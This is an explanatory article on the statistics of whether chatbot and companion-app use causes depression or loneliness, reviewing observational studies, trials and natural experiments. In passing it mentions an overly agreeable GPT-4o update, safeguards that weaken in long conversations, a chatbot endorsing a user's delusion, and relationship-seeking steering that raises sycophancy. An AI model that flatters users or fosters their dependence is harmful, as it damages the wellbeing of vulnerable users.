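Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value, in 2017. Let *a* be how many times as common the confounder is among exposed people as among unexposed people, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The largest risk ratio that the confounder could create by itself is

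*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1).

The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal and the confounder is just strong enough to produce the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting both to E gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and for a risk ratio above 1 the solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, E is about 17.5. The January survey's odds ratio of 1.3 must first be converted to a risk ratio. VanderWeele's shortcut for common outcomes is to take the square root, which gives 1.14 and an E of about 1.54. The direct conversion above gave a risk ratio of 1.20, for which E is about 1.69. Treating 1.3 as a risk ratio would give an E of 1.92 and overstate how robust the finding is.

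Loneliness could easily be that strong. Suppose that AI use has no effect on depression, and that 51.8 percent of lonely people are depressed, three times the 17.3 percent rate among other people. If a quarter of the less frequent users are lonely, the depression rate in that group will be 25.9 percent, as in the survey. If 40 percent of the daily users are lonely, their depression rate will be 31.1 percent, and loneliness will account for the entire adjusted difference.

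These figures are invented. The E-value is not evidence that daily users are lonelier, and it doesn't account for reverse causation or misreported use. But a confounder of ordinary strength would be enough to explain the association here, whereas Fisher needed an extraordinarily strong one.

To tell whether frequent chatbot use causes depression, researchers need to know how lonely people were before they began using chatbots. Adding a question about loneliness to the same survey would not be enough. If chatbots make people lonely and loneliness then makes them depressed, adjusting for that loneliness would hide part of the harm.

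### An outcome that chatbots can't affect

Another way to look for confounding is to repeat the analysis with a negative control outcome, which the suspected confounders can influence but the exposure cannot. If the exposure still appears to affect this outcome, something other than a causal effect is producing the result.

Depression scores from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would help test whether chatbot use causes depression. The survey project behind the January study has questioned about 30,000 adults roughly every three months since spring 2020, according to Perlis's talk slides, *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety* (2026). If enough people answered in both 2021 and 2025, researchers could compare the 2021 scores of people who later became daily AI users with the scores of people who didn't. If the future daily users already scored a point higher, AI could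 hardly be the reason, and the gap in 2025 would look like a difference in who takes up the technology. If the two groups scored the same in 2021, long-standing traits would be a much less likely explanation for the 2025 gap. The test would still miss anything that happened later, such as a divorce in 2024 that left someone both depressed and in need of company.

A negative control exposure is one that can't affect the outcome. For example, a woman's chatbot use next year can't cause her depression this year. If depression this year predicts chatbot use next year, even after adjusting for use this year, then either depression leads to use or something else leads to both.

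Use of AI at work is a poor control of this kind, even though it had no association with depression in the January survey. People need a job to use AI at work, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed, so having a job could hide a harmful effect of AI or confounding by loneliness. A negative control is only informative if the same confounders affect it in roughly the same way.

### The trial nobody ran

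In May 2026, Perlis and the same seven colleagues published a study with a stronger design, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). It used target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as observational data allow. The protocol for frequent AI use looks roughly like this.

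| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation by Perlis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US adults | 19,099 adults who answered a survey in June to August 2024 |
| Treatment strategies | Use AI several times a week or more, or use it less | 2,862 people who reported the first and 16,237 who reported the second |
| Assignment | A coin flip | Statistical weights that balance 41 characteristics |
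| Time zero | The day of the coin flip | The day of the first survey |
| Follow-up | Everyone, for several months | The 3,109 people who answered again between October 2024 and January 2025 |
| Outcome | Change in PHQ-9 score | Change in PHQ-9 score |

The researchers used weights in place of random assignment. They estimated each person's probability of being a frequent user from the 41 characteristics. A frequent user with an estimated probability of 20 percent would count five times, because she represents herself and four similar people who didn't use AI frequently. Perlis reports that after weighting, the two groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every characteristic.

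Without a fixed time zero, researchers can easily leave out people who quit a chatbot because it harmed them. Suppose they define sustained users as people who kept a companion app for six months, and count their outcomes from the day they installed it. This definition excludes anyone the app made so miserable that they deleted it in the second month, so the app looks safer than it is. A real trial avoids this error by counting participants in their group from the first day, whatever they do later, and the emulation follows the same rule.

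It also deals with the simplest form of reverse causation. People who were already depressed in the summer of 2024 can't make AI look harmful just by being depressed, because the outcome is how their scores changed afterwards. Other emulations go further. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* repeated its analysis without people who had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at time zero. *How work hours affect well-being* used a baseline wave of 24,579 New Zealand adults, then measured work hours at the next wave and well-being at the one after, so it had a record of how people were before the exposure. It also estimated the effect of working ten hours more or ten hours fewer than people otherwise would. For a regulator considering a time limit on chatbots, an estimate of the effect of an hour's less use each day would be more useful than a comparison of frequent users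 with everyone else.

An emulation can balance only the characteristics that were measured. If lonely people used AI more and the 41 characteristics did not capture their loneliness, the estimate would still be biased, most likely towards making AI look harmful. Bias could also hide a real harm, because frequent users tend to be richer and better educated, and they may have other advantages that income and education don't fully reflect.

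### How much harm a null result allows

Frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to cause more depressive symptoms in most US adults. This conclusion is well supported for large average effects over a few months.

The data would also fit a modest average effect, harmful or beneficial, that a regulator could not call negligible. In the January survey, a difference of 1.1 points in average score went with a difference of 6.1 percentage points in the share of people with at least moderate depression. At that ratio, the top of the interval, 0.59 points, would correspond to about three more people with at least moderate depression in every hundred frequent users, and the bottom to about five fewer.

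The null result doesn't quite contradict the January survey either. The January figures of about one point were for daily users, whereas the emulated trial grouped daily users with people who used AI several times a week. In the January survey, daily users made up 54 percent of that combined group. If the share was similar in 2024 and AI harmed only daily users, by one point each, the average effect in the combined group would be about 0.54 points, just inside the interval.

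Many of the frequent users had presumably started well before the first survey. If AI had lowered someone's mood in the spring of 2024 and kept it low, her depression score would have been high at both surveys, with no change between them. Anyone who tried AI, felt worse and gave it up before the summer would have counted as an infrequent user. A cleaner emulation would follow people from when they first became frequent users, but finding enough of them would require a much larger survey.

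The result is even weaker evidence about vulnerable users. If AI raised the scores of one frequent user in ten by five points, which clinicians usually regard as a meaningful change, and did not affect the other nine, the average would rise by only 0.5 points. The researchers looked for such people using causal forests, an algorithm that searches combinations of baseline characteristics for groups in which AI use has a different effect. It found no significant variation (p = 0.81). But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them remained at follow-up, so a vulnerable tenth would be about 47 people. The algorithm also can't identify a vulnerability that the researchers didn't ask about.

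Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, which suggests one group to look at. The study compared users at a single point in time, so, like the January survey, it can't show whether chatbot use lowered well-being or followed from it. But researchers could measure the size of people's social networks in advance.

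The emulated trial provides very little evidence about companion apps, because it grouped together frequent users of any generative AI. It also had no participants under 18. Its data end on 8 January 2025, before OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and before the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025. The January survey was published first but used later data, and its fieldwork overlapped with the few days when that update was live.

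HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' suggestion that confounding may explain earlier findings from one-off surveys. They are probably at least partly right, but changes in the products or in who used them could also explain why the two studies differ. Running the January analysis on the first survey of the emulated trial would help distinguish these explanations. If frequent users already had higher scores in the summer of 2024 and the gap did not grow afterward, confounding or reverse causation would be the better explanation. If there was no gap in 2024, something changed before the spring of 2025.

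All of this assumes that the people who returned for the follow-up survey resembled the 83.7 percent who didn't. The researchers gave more weight to returners who resembled the missing people at the first survey, which helps correct for differences that existed then but not for what happened to people afterwards. Suppose 30 percent of frequent users and 25 percent of others are depressed at follow-up, and AI caused the whole difference. In both groups, 18 percent of the people who aren't depressed return. Among depressed people, 7 percent of the frequent users return, compared with 9 percent of the others. Then 14.3 percent of the returners in each group are depressed, so a two-point difference in return rates has hidden a real harm. An equally small difference in the other direction could make AI appear harmful when it isn't.

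### A year with Character.AI

For companion apps, the best evidence of this kind is *Living with AI Companions*, the study of Character.AI users. It surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered a second survey between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers measured well-being with six statements, including "I feel lonely", and how intensively people used the app with seven questions about time, routine and attachment.

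The study's main model has two steps. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use at the start scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on it a year later. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the one-year follow-up scored 0.08 lower on well-being at the same time, after adjusting for their well-being and use at the start. Multiplying the two gives a statistically significant indirect association of about −0.03 between early use and later well-being, through sustained use (p = 0.025). The direct association, which excludes the path through later use, was also −0.03 but was not significant, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06.

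The results for two other aspects of use were similar, and all the associations were small. The indirect association was −0.02 for confiding in the app. For companionship, it was also −0.02 when the researchers classified people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots, but −0.01 and not significant when they used people's answers about their main purpose in using them.

The word "indirect" suggests that early use leads to later use, which then lowers well-being, but the data establish the order of only the first step. Later use and later well-being were measured in the same questionnaire, so the −0.08 could reflect an effect in either direction. For example, a man whose relationship ends eight months into the study might become miserable and start talking to the app every night. At follow-up, his use would be heavier and his well-being lower than his first answers would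 predict, so his case would count as evidence that sustained use lowers well-being. Adjusting for his initial well-being wouldn't correct this, because he felt fine then. The model also has no path from earlier well-being to later use, so it can't show whether unhappy people turn to the app.

The researchers tried to address the timing with a simulation. They replaced use at follow-up with various blends of use at the start and use at follow-up, to imitate a measurement taken in between. The association between use and well-being was negative for every blend, which they regard as a sign of robustness. But it was strongest when the blend gave more weight to follow-up and weakened as the weight shifted towards the start. We would expect this pattern if unhappiness drives use, or if the app's effects are real but short-lived. The simulation cannot show whether use or well-being changed first,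 because it only blends two existing measurements of use.

The sum of the direct and indirect associations, about −0.06, is less open to this objection. It means that people whose use was one standard deviation heavier at the start had well-being about 0.06 lower a year later, so the use clearly came before the outcome. Confounding remains possible, since the researchers adjusted only for initial well-being, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app. Half of the original participants had already used the app for more than a year, so any early harm or benefit was included in their initial well-being.

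The study's other proposed mechanism is that chatbots replace human company. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). But the researchers asked about time with other people only at follow-up, so their data can't distinguish someone who stopped seeing friends because of the app from someone who had hardly seen anyone for years before installing it. The mechanism is plausible, but asking the same question in both surveys would have tested it much better.

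Dropout was less severe than in the emulated trial, but heavier users were less likely to return, and so were happier ones. Much of the dropout was because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone at the start and 4.41 among those who returned a year later, but part of that drop comes from happier people having left, so not all of it is an effect of the app.

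Selection like this can also create a link between heavy use and unhappiness among those who stay. Adjusting for use and well-being at the start removes most of this problem if people's decisions to leave depended only on those starting levels. If the decisions depended just as strongly on use and well-being later in the year, a rough calculation gives a spurious correlation of about −0.03 between the two, which would explain a sizeable part of the −0.08 but not all of it.

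The researchers' correction for dropout relies heavily on the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. For the correction to work well, that number should affect whether people return but have no separate connection with their well-being. The second condition is debatable, because people who do many paid surveys may be short of money, out of work or often alone at home.

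### Lonely before or lonely after?

Surveying people more than twice would help to establish the order of events. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year, and 979 completed every round. At each round, between 26 and 30 percent had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice about life decisions. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), reports effects in both directions. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one round tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

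The second result depends on which measure is used. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. Chatbots may affect the feeling of isolation without affecting how connected people are overall, or the single question may be noisy enough to have produced the result by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

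*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers also asked about major life events, such as moving house or breaking up with a partner. A break-up tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use. Break-ups are therefore less likely to explain the average result, though people become lonely for many reasons that don't appear on a list of life events.

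*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study of students in China, measured depressive symptoms in all three survey rounds and adjusted for them each time, so that general distress would not be mistaken for an effect of chatbots. Researchers who use repeated surveys have to decide whether to make this adjustment. It is sensible if distress comes first, but if chatbot use causes the distress, it removes part of the effect they are looking for. The study therefore presents its results as predictions adjusted for distress.

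Folk and Dunn's study tracked loneliness rather than depression, and it did not assign people to use or avoid chatbots. But it is the only one of these studies that tested both directions over several rounds in a large sample of adults. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both of the study's measures, while chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one. For now, the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

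## What does it prove if harm rises with use?

In the January 2026 survey, people who used AI every day had more depressive symptoms than people who never used it. This would be stronger evidence of harm if symptoms rose with each step up in use. Epidemiologists call this pattern a dose-response gradient, and Bradford Hill listed it among the things to consider before inferring that an exposure causes a disease. His example came from his research with Richard Doll on British doctors. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 in every 1,000 who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24 a day and 2.27 at 25 or more.

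Those figures are hard to explain by an inherited trait, which Fisher blamed for the link between smoking and cancer. A trait that caused cancer and made people take up smoking, without affecting how much they smoked, could explain why smokers got more cancer than non-smokers. But heavy smokers would then have the same risk as light ones. To explain the gradient, the trait would also have to be more common among people who smoked more. A gradient is therefore good evidence against confounders that don't rise with the dose, but poor evidence against loneliness, which probably rises with chatbot use.

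### A gradient made of loneliness

In the invented figures below, chatbots have no effect on anyone. Lonely people have a 40 percent chance of being depressed and other people have a 10 percent chance, no matter how much they use chatbots. But lonely people use chatbots more.

| Daily chatbot use | Depressed, among lonely people | Depressed, among other people | Depressed, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
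| Under 10 minutes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Over 60 minutes | 240 of 600 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The last column rises by six points at each step, but the rise disappears when we look at lonely people and everyone else separately.

Real data are rarely this simple, because loneliness comes in degrees. Suppose 30 percent of mildly lonely people are depressed, and 50 percent of severely lonely people are. If a quarter of lonely light users and three quarters of lonely heavy users are severely lonely, and the rest are mildly lonely, then depression among lonely people will rise with use from 35 percent to 45 percent. Researchers who had asked only whether people were lonely, and not how lonely, would adjust for loneliness, still find that depression rose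 with use, and perhaps conclude that chatbots caused the increase.

Reverse causation can also make harm appear to rise with use. PsyPost describes research in which students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. Someone who opens the app whenever she feels low will use it more if she has more bad days, even if the app has no effect on her. In the same research, students who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

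### Real harm without a slope

A finding that harm doesn't rise with use is not very reassuring either. With thalidomide, the timing of a dose mattered more than the number of tablets. A chatbot might similarly cause harm in one conversation, by endorsing a delusion that the user then acts on. More hours of use would add little risk, so heavy users would be harmed about as often as light users even though the chatbot had caused the harm.

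Harm may also begin only above a threshold. The first half hour a day with a companion app may replace television, while the third half hour may replace sleep. A study in which nobody used the app for more than half an hour would miss that harm. Thresholds are hard to see in a large population because they differ between people. If one user starts losing sleep at one hour a day, another at two and a third at three, the share of people harmed rises gradually with use, even though each person's risk jumps at their own threshold.

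The relationship between use and harm can also change direction. If a few conversations relieve loneliness but many take time away from friends, moderate users would do better than both non-users and heavy users. A straight line fitted to such data can be flat. If the people an app harms soon delete it, heavy users can look healthier than light ones.

### A dose of what?

With cigarettes the dose is fairly obvious. With chatbots, researchers have at least five candidates, and they can rank the same users differently.

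Minutes are the easiest measure of use to limit and the most common choice. Messages are easy to count, but people speak and type at different rates and may put several questions into one typed message. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) therefore measured use in minutes when they compared voice with text in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

Neither total captures the length of a single conversation. Someone who talks for five minutes a day for four weeks has the same monthly total as someone who stays up one night talking for 140 minutes, but only the second has lost sleep. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The number of months someone has used a chatbot would matter most if attachment builds slowly, but it is the hardest measure to interpret because unhappy users leave and the model changes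 in the meantime.

Harm can appear to rise with use simply because longer conversations give detection software more chances to make a mistake. One version of the software that Phang and colleagues used to detect emotional content counted a conversation as emotional if any message in it was. If such software wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary messages, it would flag about 10 percent of ordinary 10-message conversations and 63 percent of 100-message ones. Phang and colleagues ran an analysis that adjusted for this problem.

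The fifth candidate is how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, for instance by claiming feelings or confiding in them. It describes what the chatbot does, while the other four describe how much of it people get. A company can set it directly, so researchers can randomise it without making anyone talk for longer.

### Minutes inside a trial

People most often cite a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as evidence that harm rises with minutes of use. The trial, led by Cathy Mengying Fang and published in March 2025, recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. It took place before the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025.

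The experiment randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot and a daily task. The chatbot used text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

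The researchers asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them continue as long as they liked, so the time people spent talking was not randomly assigned. There was also no group without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues report that participants were on average less lonely after four weeks, but we can't tell whether ChatGPT helped or they would have felt better anyway.

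Participants who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, and the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. Fortune (2025) began its story by suggesting that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The trial's randomisation provides no evidence for this, though it is possible.

The effects were also small. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups from lightest to heaviest use, the average changes over the study were no more than a few tenths of a point, on scales of four to six points. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues point out in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025) that the largest interaction in the trial's analysis of conversation topics had a coefficient of 0.05. They equate this with a correlation of about 0.05, which would account for about 0.25% of the variation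 between people. By contrast, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.877.

We would expect small effects from small doses. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about 149 minutes over the four weeks, slightly more than the 140 the researchers had asked for. Even the most engaged averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Ophir and colleagues think the more plausible explanation is that distressed people talked for longer, rather than that so little use made people lonely or dependent. They are probably right, but such low use also makes the trial weak evidence about people who use a chatbot for hours a day. Ophir and colleagues also accept that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

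Their statistical argument is less convincing. They imagine a participant called Jonny, who starts the month with the maximum loneliness score of 32 and finishes with 22. He has improved a great deal but is still lonelier than most people, so if he also talked a lot, heavy use might seem to go with loneliness. But the trial's analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start. In simplified form, it fitted

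final loneliness = a + b × initial loneliness + c × minutes.

The number c describes how final loneliness differs with use among people who started out equally lonely. Jonny's comparison is with others who began at 32, and if they improved less than he did, his case counts in favour of heavy use. Ophir and colleagues recommend analysing the change in loneliness instead. Subtracting initial loneliness from both sides gives

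change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × initial loneliness + c × minutes,

and c is exactly the same. Leaving initial loneliness out of the second equation would change c, but it could introduce a new bias, since people with extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average whatever they do.

Reverse causation and confounding are still serious possibilities, though for other reasons. Eight questions measure loneliness imperfectly, so of two people who both score 20, one may be lonelier but have answered on an unusually good day. That person may well both talk to the chatbot more and score higher four weeks later. A break-up between the two measurements could also increase both use and loneliness, as in the Character.AI study.

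A further difficulty is that the researchers took the starting measurement of dependence at the end of the first week. If some people became attached within days, that measurement already included their attachment.

Randomized comparisons also need care. Phang and colleagues report that people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, after controlling for how long they used the chatbot. But the assignment may itself affect how long people use it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps contented people talking for twenty minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Comparing twenty-minute users would then mean comparing contented people with lonely ones, and voice would look protective even if it had no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid this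 problem. Dropout could still bias the result, since more than six in ten recruits did not complete the study.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues also studied people who used ChatGPT in their ordinary lives, much more heavily than participants did in the trial. They defined power users as people who, on at least one day in late 2024, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared these people with a random sample of other users of the feature.

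In a short survey of 1,743 power users and 2,333 others in November 2024, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The difference was clearer in an automatic analysis of conversations. Every emotional cue the researchers looked for was more common among power users, and some were more than twice as common.

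These cues were spread unevenly across users, which the averages don't show. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most of the detectors in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. Regular emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth, and for a few people a given cue appeared in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore different from emotional use, and a limit on minutes would fall on many people who were practising Spanish or talking through a work problem.

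The researchers also followed power users over time. Emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent for most of them, but rose steadily for a minority. The first result offers limited reassurance because people entered this group on one of their heaviest days of use. If that day fell in a bad week, the cues would tend to become less frequent afterwards regardless of what ChatGPT did. The researchers add that they knew too little about people's lives to say whether the rises came from the model or from other events in those lives.

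In these data, the use of pet names rises especially steeply with how strongly users consider ChatGPT a friend. ChatGPT used a pet name for the user in 0.8 percent of conversations with people who strongly disagreed that it was a friend, and in 11.2 percent with people who strongly agreed. Pet names may make people feel befriended, but users can also tell ChatGPT how to address them, and those who already think of it as a friend may ask for pet names. Observing more users wouldn't separate these explanations, because users partly control whether ChatGPT uses pet names.

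### When researchers set the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, took that choice away. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Kirk and colleagues computed a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes a model more relationship-seeking when added to its activations, and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Adding the full vector made the model warm, humorous and inclined to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The five doses they used were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the unaltered model.

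Steering kept the model's manner more stable than written instructions did. When simulated users asked for a friendlier or more tool-like manner, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, even at doses beyond those in the trials. The scores of models given written instructions moved by about four points. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, and the model lost little coherence.

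In the main trial, in spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 400 people received each dose. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who began the four weeks of conversations, 91 percent finished. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

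The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking doses and the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome over four weeks | Difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.04 points |
| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.34 points |
| Relying on the model (0–100) | +2.71 points |
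| Intending to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Kirk and colleagues call the first outcome separation distress. They assigned the dose at random, so loneliness can't explain the six-point difference, though it could explain the gradient in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The difference is good evidence that a model's manner affects how attached people feel to it.

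But people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time. In the first session, they found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to enjoy the relationship-avoiding models more. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which someone keeps wanting a thing while liking it less. They classified 23 percent of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that relationship-seeking produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it.

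That last figure sounds more clinical than it is, because participants counted as cases if their enjoyment fell at all and their separation distress rose at all. Distress rose on average in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. Someone who enjoys daily conversations a little less after a month, and is a little sad that they are ending, is not necessarily dependent on the model. Separation distress is a surrogate outcome here, used in place of the loss of control or dropped friendships that would worry a regulator.

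The trial found no discernible benefit or harm to health from four weeks of using a relationship-seeking chatbot. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average difference. As in the emulated trial of AI use and depression, the average could still hide harm to a vulnerable minority. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show whether either is better than using no chatbot.

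Discussing emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy did (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). But the emotional group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed the benefit of doing something else with the time. This is plausible but less certain, because who joined which trial was not randomized.

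The same caution applies to repeated exposure. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's intention to seek AI companionship after four weeks of conversations, but had no detectable effect a month after a single conversation. Repetition may explain the difference, but so could a short-lived effect, because the first group answered on the day of their last conversation and the second answered after a month without any.

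### What a limit on the dose would do

Attachment rose with the dose only up to a point. Separation distress, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship were all highest around 0.5 and lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive model off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28, not far below the peak.

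If a regulator capped relationship-seeking at 0.5, on the assumption that more is always worse, a company with a model at 1 would have to turn it down to 0.5, and its average user would become more attached. A cap near 0 would make more sense on this curve, but people would lose some of the short-term lift in mood that the warmer models gave them. Also, of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 percent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at other doses.

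The peak also describes average attachment, which can hide harm to the people a rule is meant to protect. Suppose ten users all score 50 for attachment at a dose of 0.5. At a dose of 1, eight are put off and fall to 40, while two are captivated and rise to 80. The average drops to 48, even though the two most vulnerable users have become far more attached. People in the trial stayed with whatever model they received, partly because the researchers paid them, but in ordinary life the two captivated users would keep the app while the other eight would uninstall it.

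It is also uncertain which trait a rule should limit. The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well, raising its scores on sycophancy tests from 37 percent at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5. Some of the attachment may have come from flattery and agreement, which a company could reduce while keeping the model friendly.

The trial's doses were also small in total time. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 100 and 200 minutes in a month, while some of the teenagers in OpenAI's October 2026 report spent more than 180 minutes on ChatGPT without a break. The trial's participants were all adults who had passed checks of attention and engagement before it began. They chose their topics from a menu and had a button for reporting harm. These precautions were sensible, but they make the findings a poor guide to how a companion app affects a fifteen-year-old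 who talks to it until three in the morning.

There is even less evidence for a daily time limit. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chose how long to use the chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues' trial randomized how the model behaved but kept everyone's sessions short. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) came closer to varying the amount of use. For five weeks, 60 people used the internet and AI as usual, while the researchers encouraged another 89 to use Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations. But encouraging these conversations among people who may have had few could have different effects from limiting them for people who have many. Someone who relies on a chatbot every night could be worse off for losing it, even if she would have been better off never starting.

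## What can bans and model changes reveal?

Companies and governments fairly often take chatbots away from people who rely on them, which researchers can hardly do at random. A companion app's maker may run out of money, or a regulator may block a service over a privacy dispute. Epidemiologists call such an event a natural experiment if its cause has nothing to do with users' health. Lonely and contented users lose the app on the same day, so loneliness can't explain who lost it.

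Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without the ban or model change. They can do this in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

### Replacing the coin flip

In an interrupted time series, researchers follow one group and check whether an outcome departs from its earlier trend after a ban or model change. Suppose a helpline takes 100, 110 and 120 calls from lonely teenagers in the three months before a country blocks companion apps, and 125 in the month after. At the old rate, calls would have reached 130, so the block seems to have prevented five, even though calls still rose. This estimate is right only if calls would have kept rising by ten a month and nothing else that affects calls changed at the same time. If the block began in the same week as the school holidays, we couldn't tell their effects apart.

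A comparison group helps with the holidays. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in a group that the event did not affect. Suppose the share of teenagers in serious distress goes from 20 to 23 percent in the country with the block, and from 18 to 22 percent in a neighbouring country without one. The estimated effect of the block is then

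(23 − 20) − (22 − 18) = −1 percentage point.

Distress rose after the block, but by less than in the neighbouring country. This comparison assumes that, without the block, distress would have changed at the same pace in both countries, even if it started at different levels. Researchers call this parallel trends. Similar trends before the block make the assumption more believable but don't guarantee that it held afterwards.

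Some rules have a cutoff, such as an eighteenth birthday. In a regression discontinuity study, researchers compare people just on either side of the cutoff. A person who turned 18 last week is much like one who will turn 18 next week, so if only the first may use an app, a sudden jump in distress at the cutoff is probably an effect of access. This assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff and that people can't choose which side they are on.

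The last design uses an instrumental variable, something that changes whether people use a chatbot but has no other connection with their health. The coin flip in a randomised trial is the ideal instrument. Outside trials, researchers have to find an instrument. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an event that might work as one. The companion app SpicyChat disappeared from Apple's App Store and later stopped working for people who had already installed it, so they had to use the website instead.

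Suppose that 70 percent of its iPhone users and 90 percent of its Android users were still using it two months later. Suppose also that the iPhone users' depression scores fell by 0.2 points relative to the Android users' scores. The effect of continued use is the difference in outcome divided by the difference in use:

−0.2 ÷ (0.70 − 0.90) = 1 point.

The calculation assumes that iPhone and Android users' scores would have moved together without the app's removal, and that the removal affected scores only by making some people stop using the app. The result applies only to those people. They gave up the app over a minor inconvenience, so they were probably its least attached users, and stopping might affect more attached users quite differently.

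### When users pick the date

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to study Replika. They searched posts from January 2023 to February 2025 in the largest Replika forum on Reddit and found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting date, and collected what that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after it.

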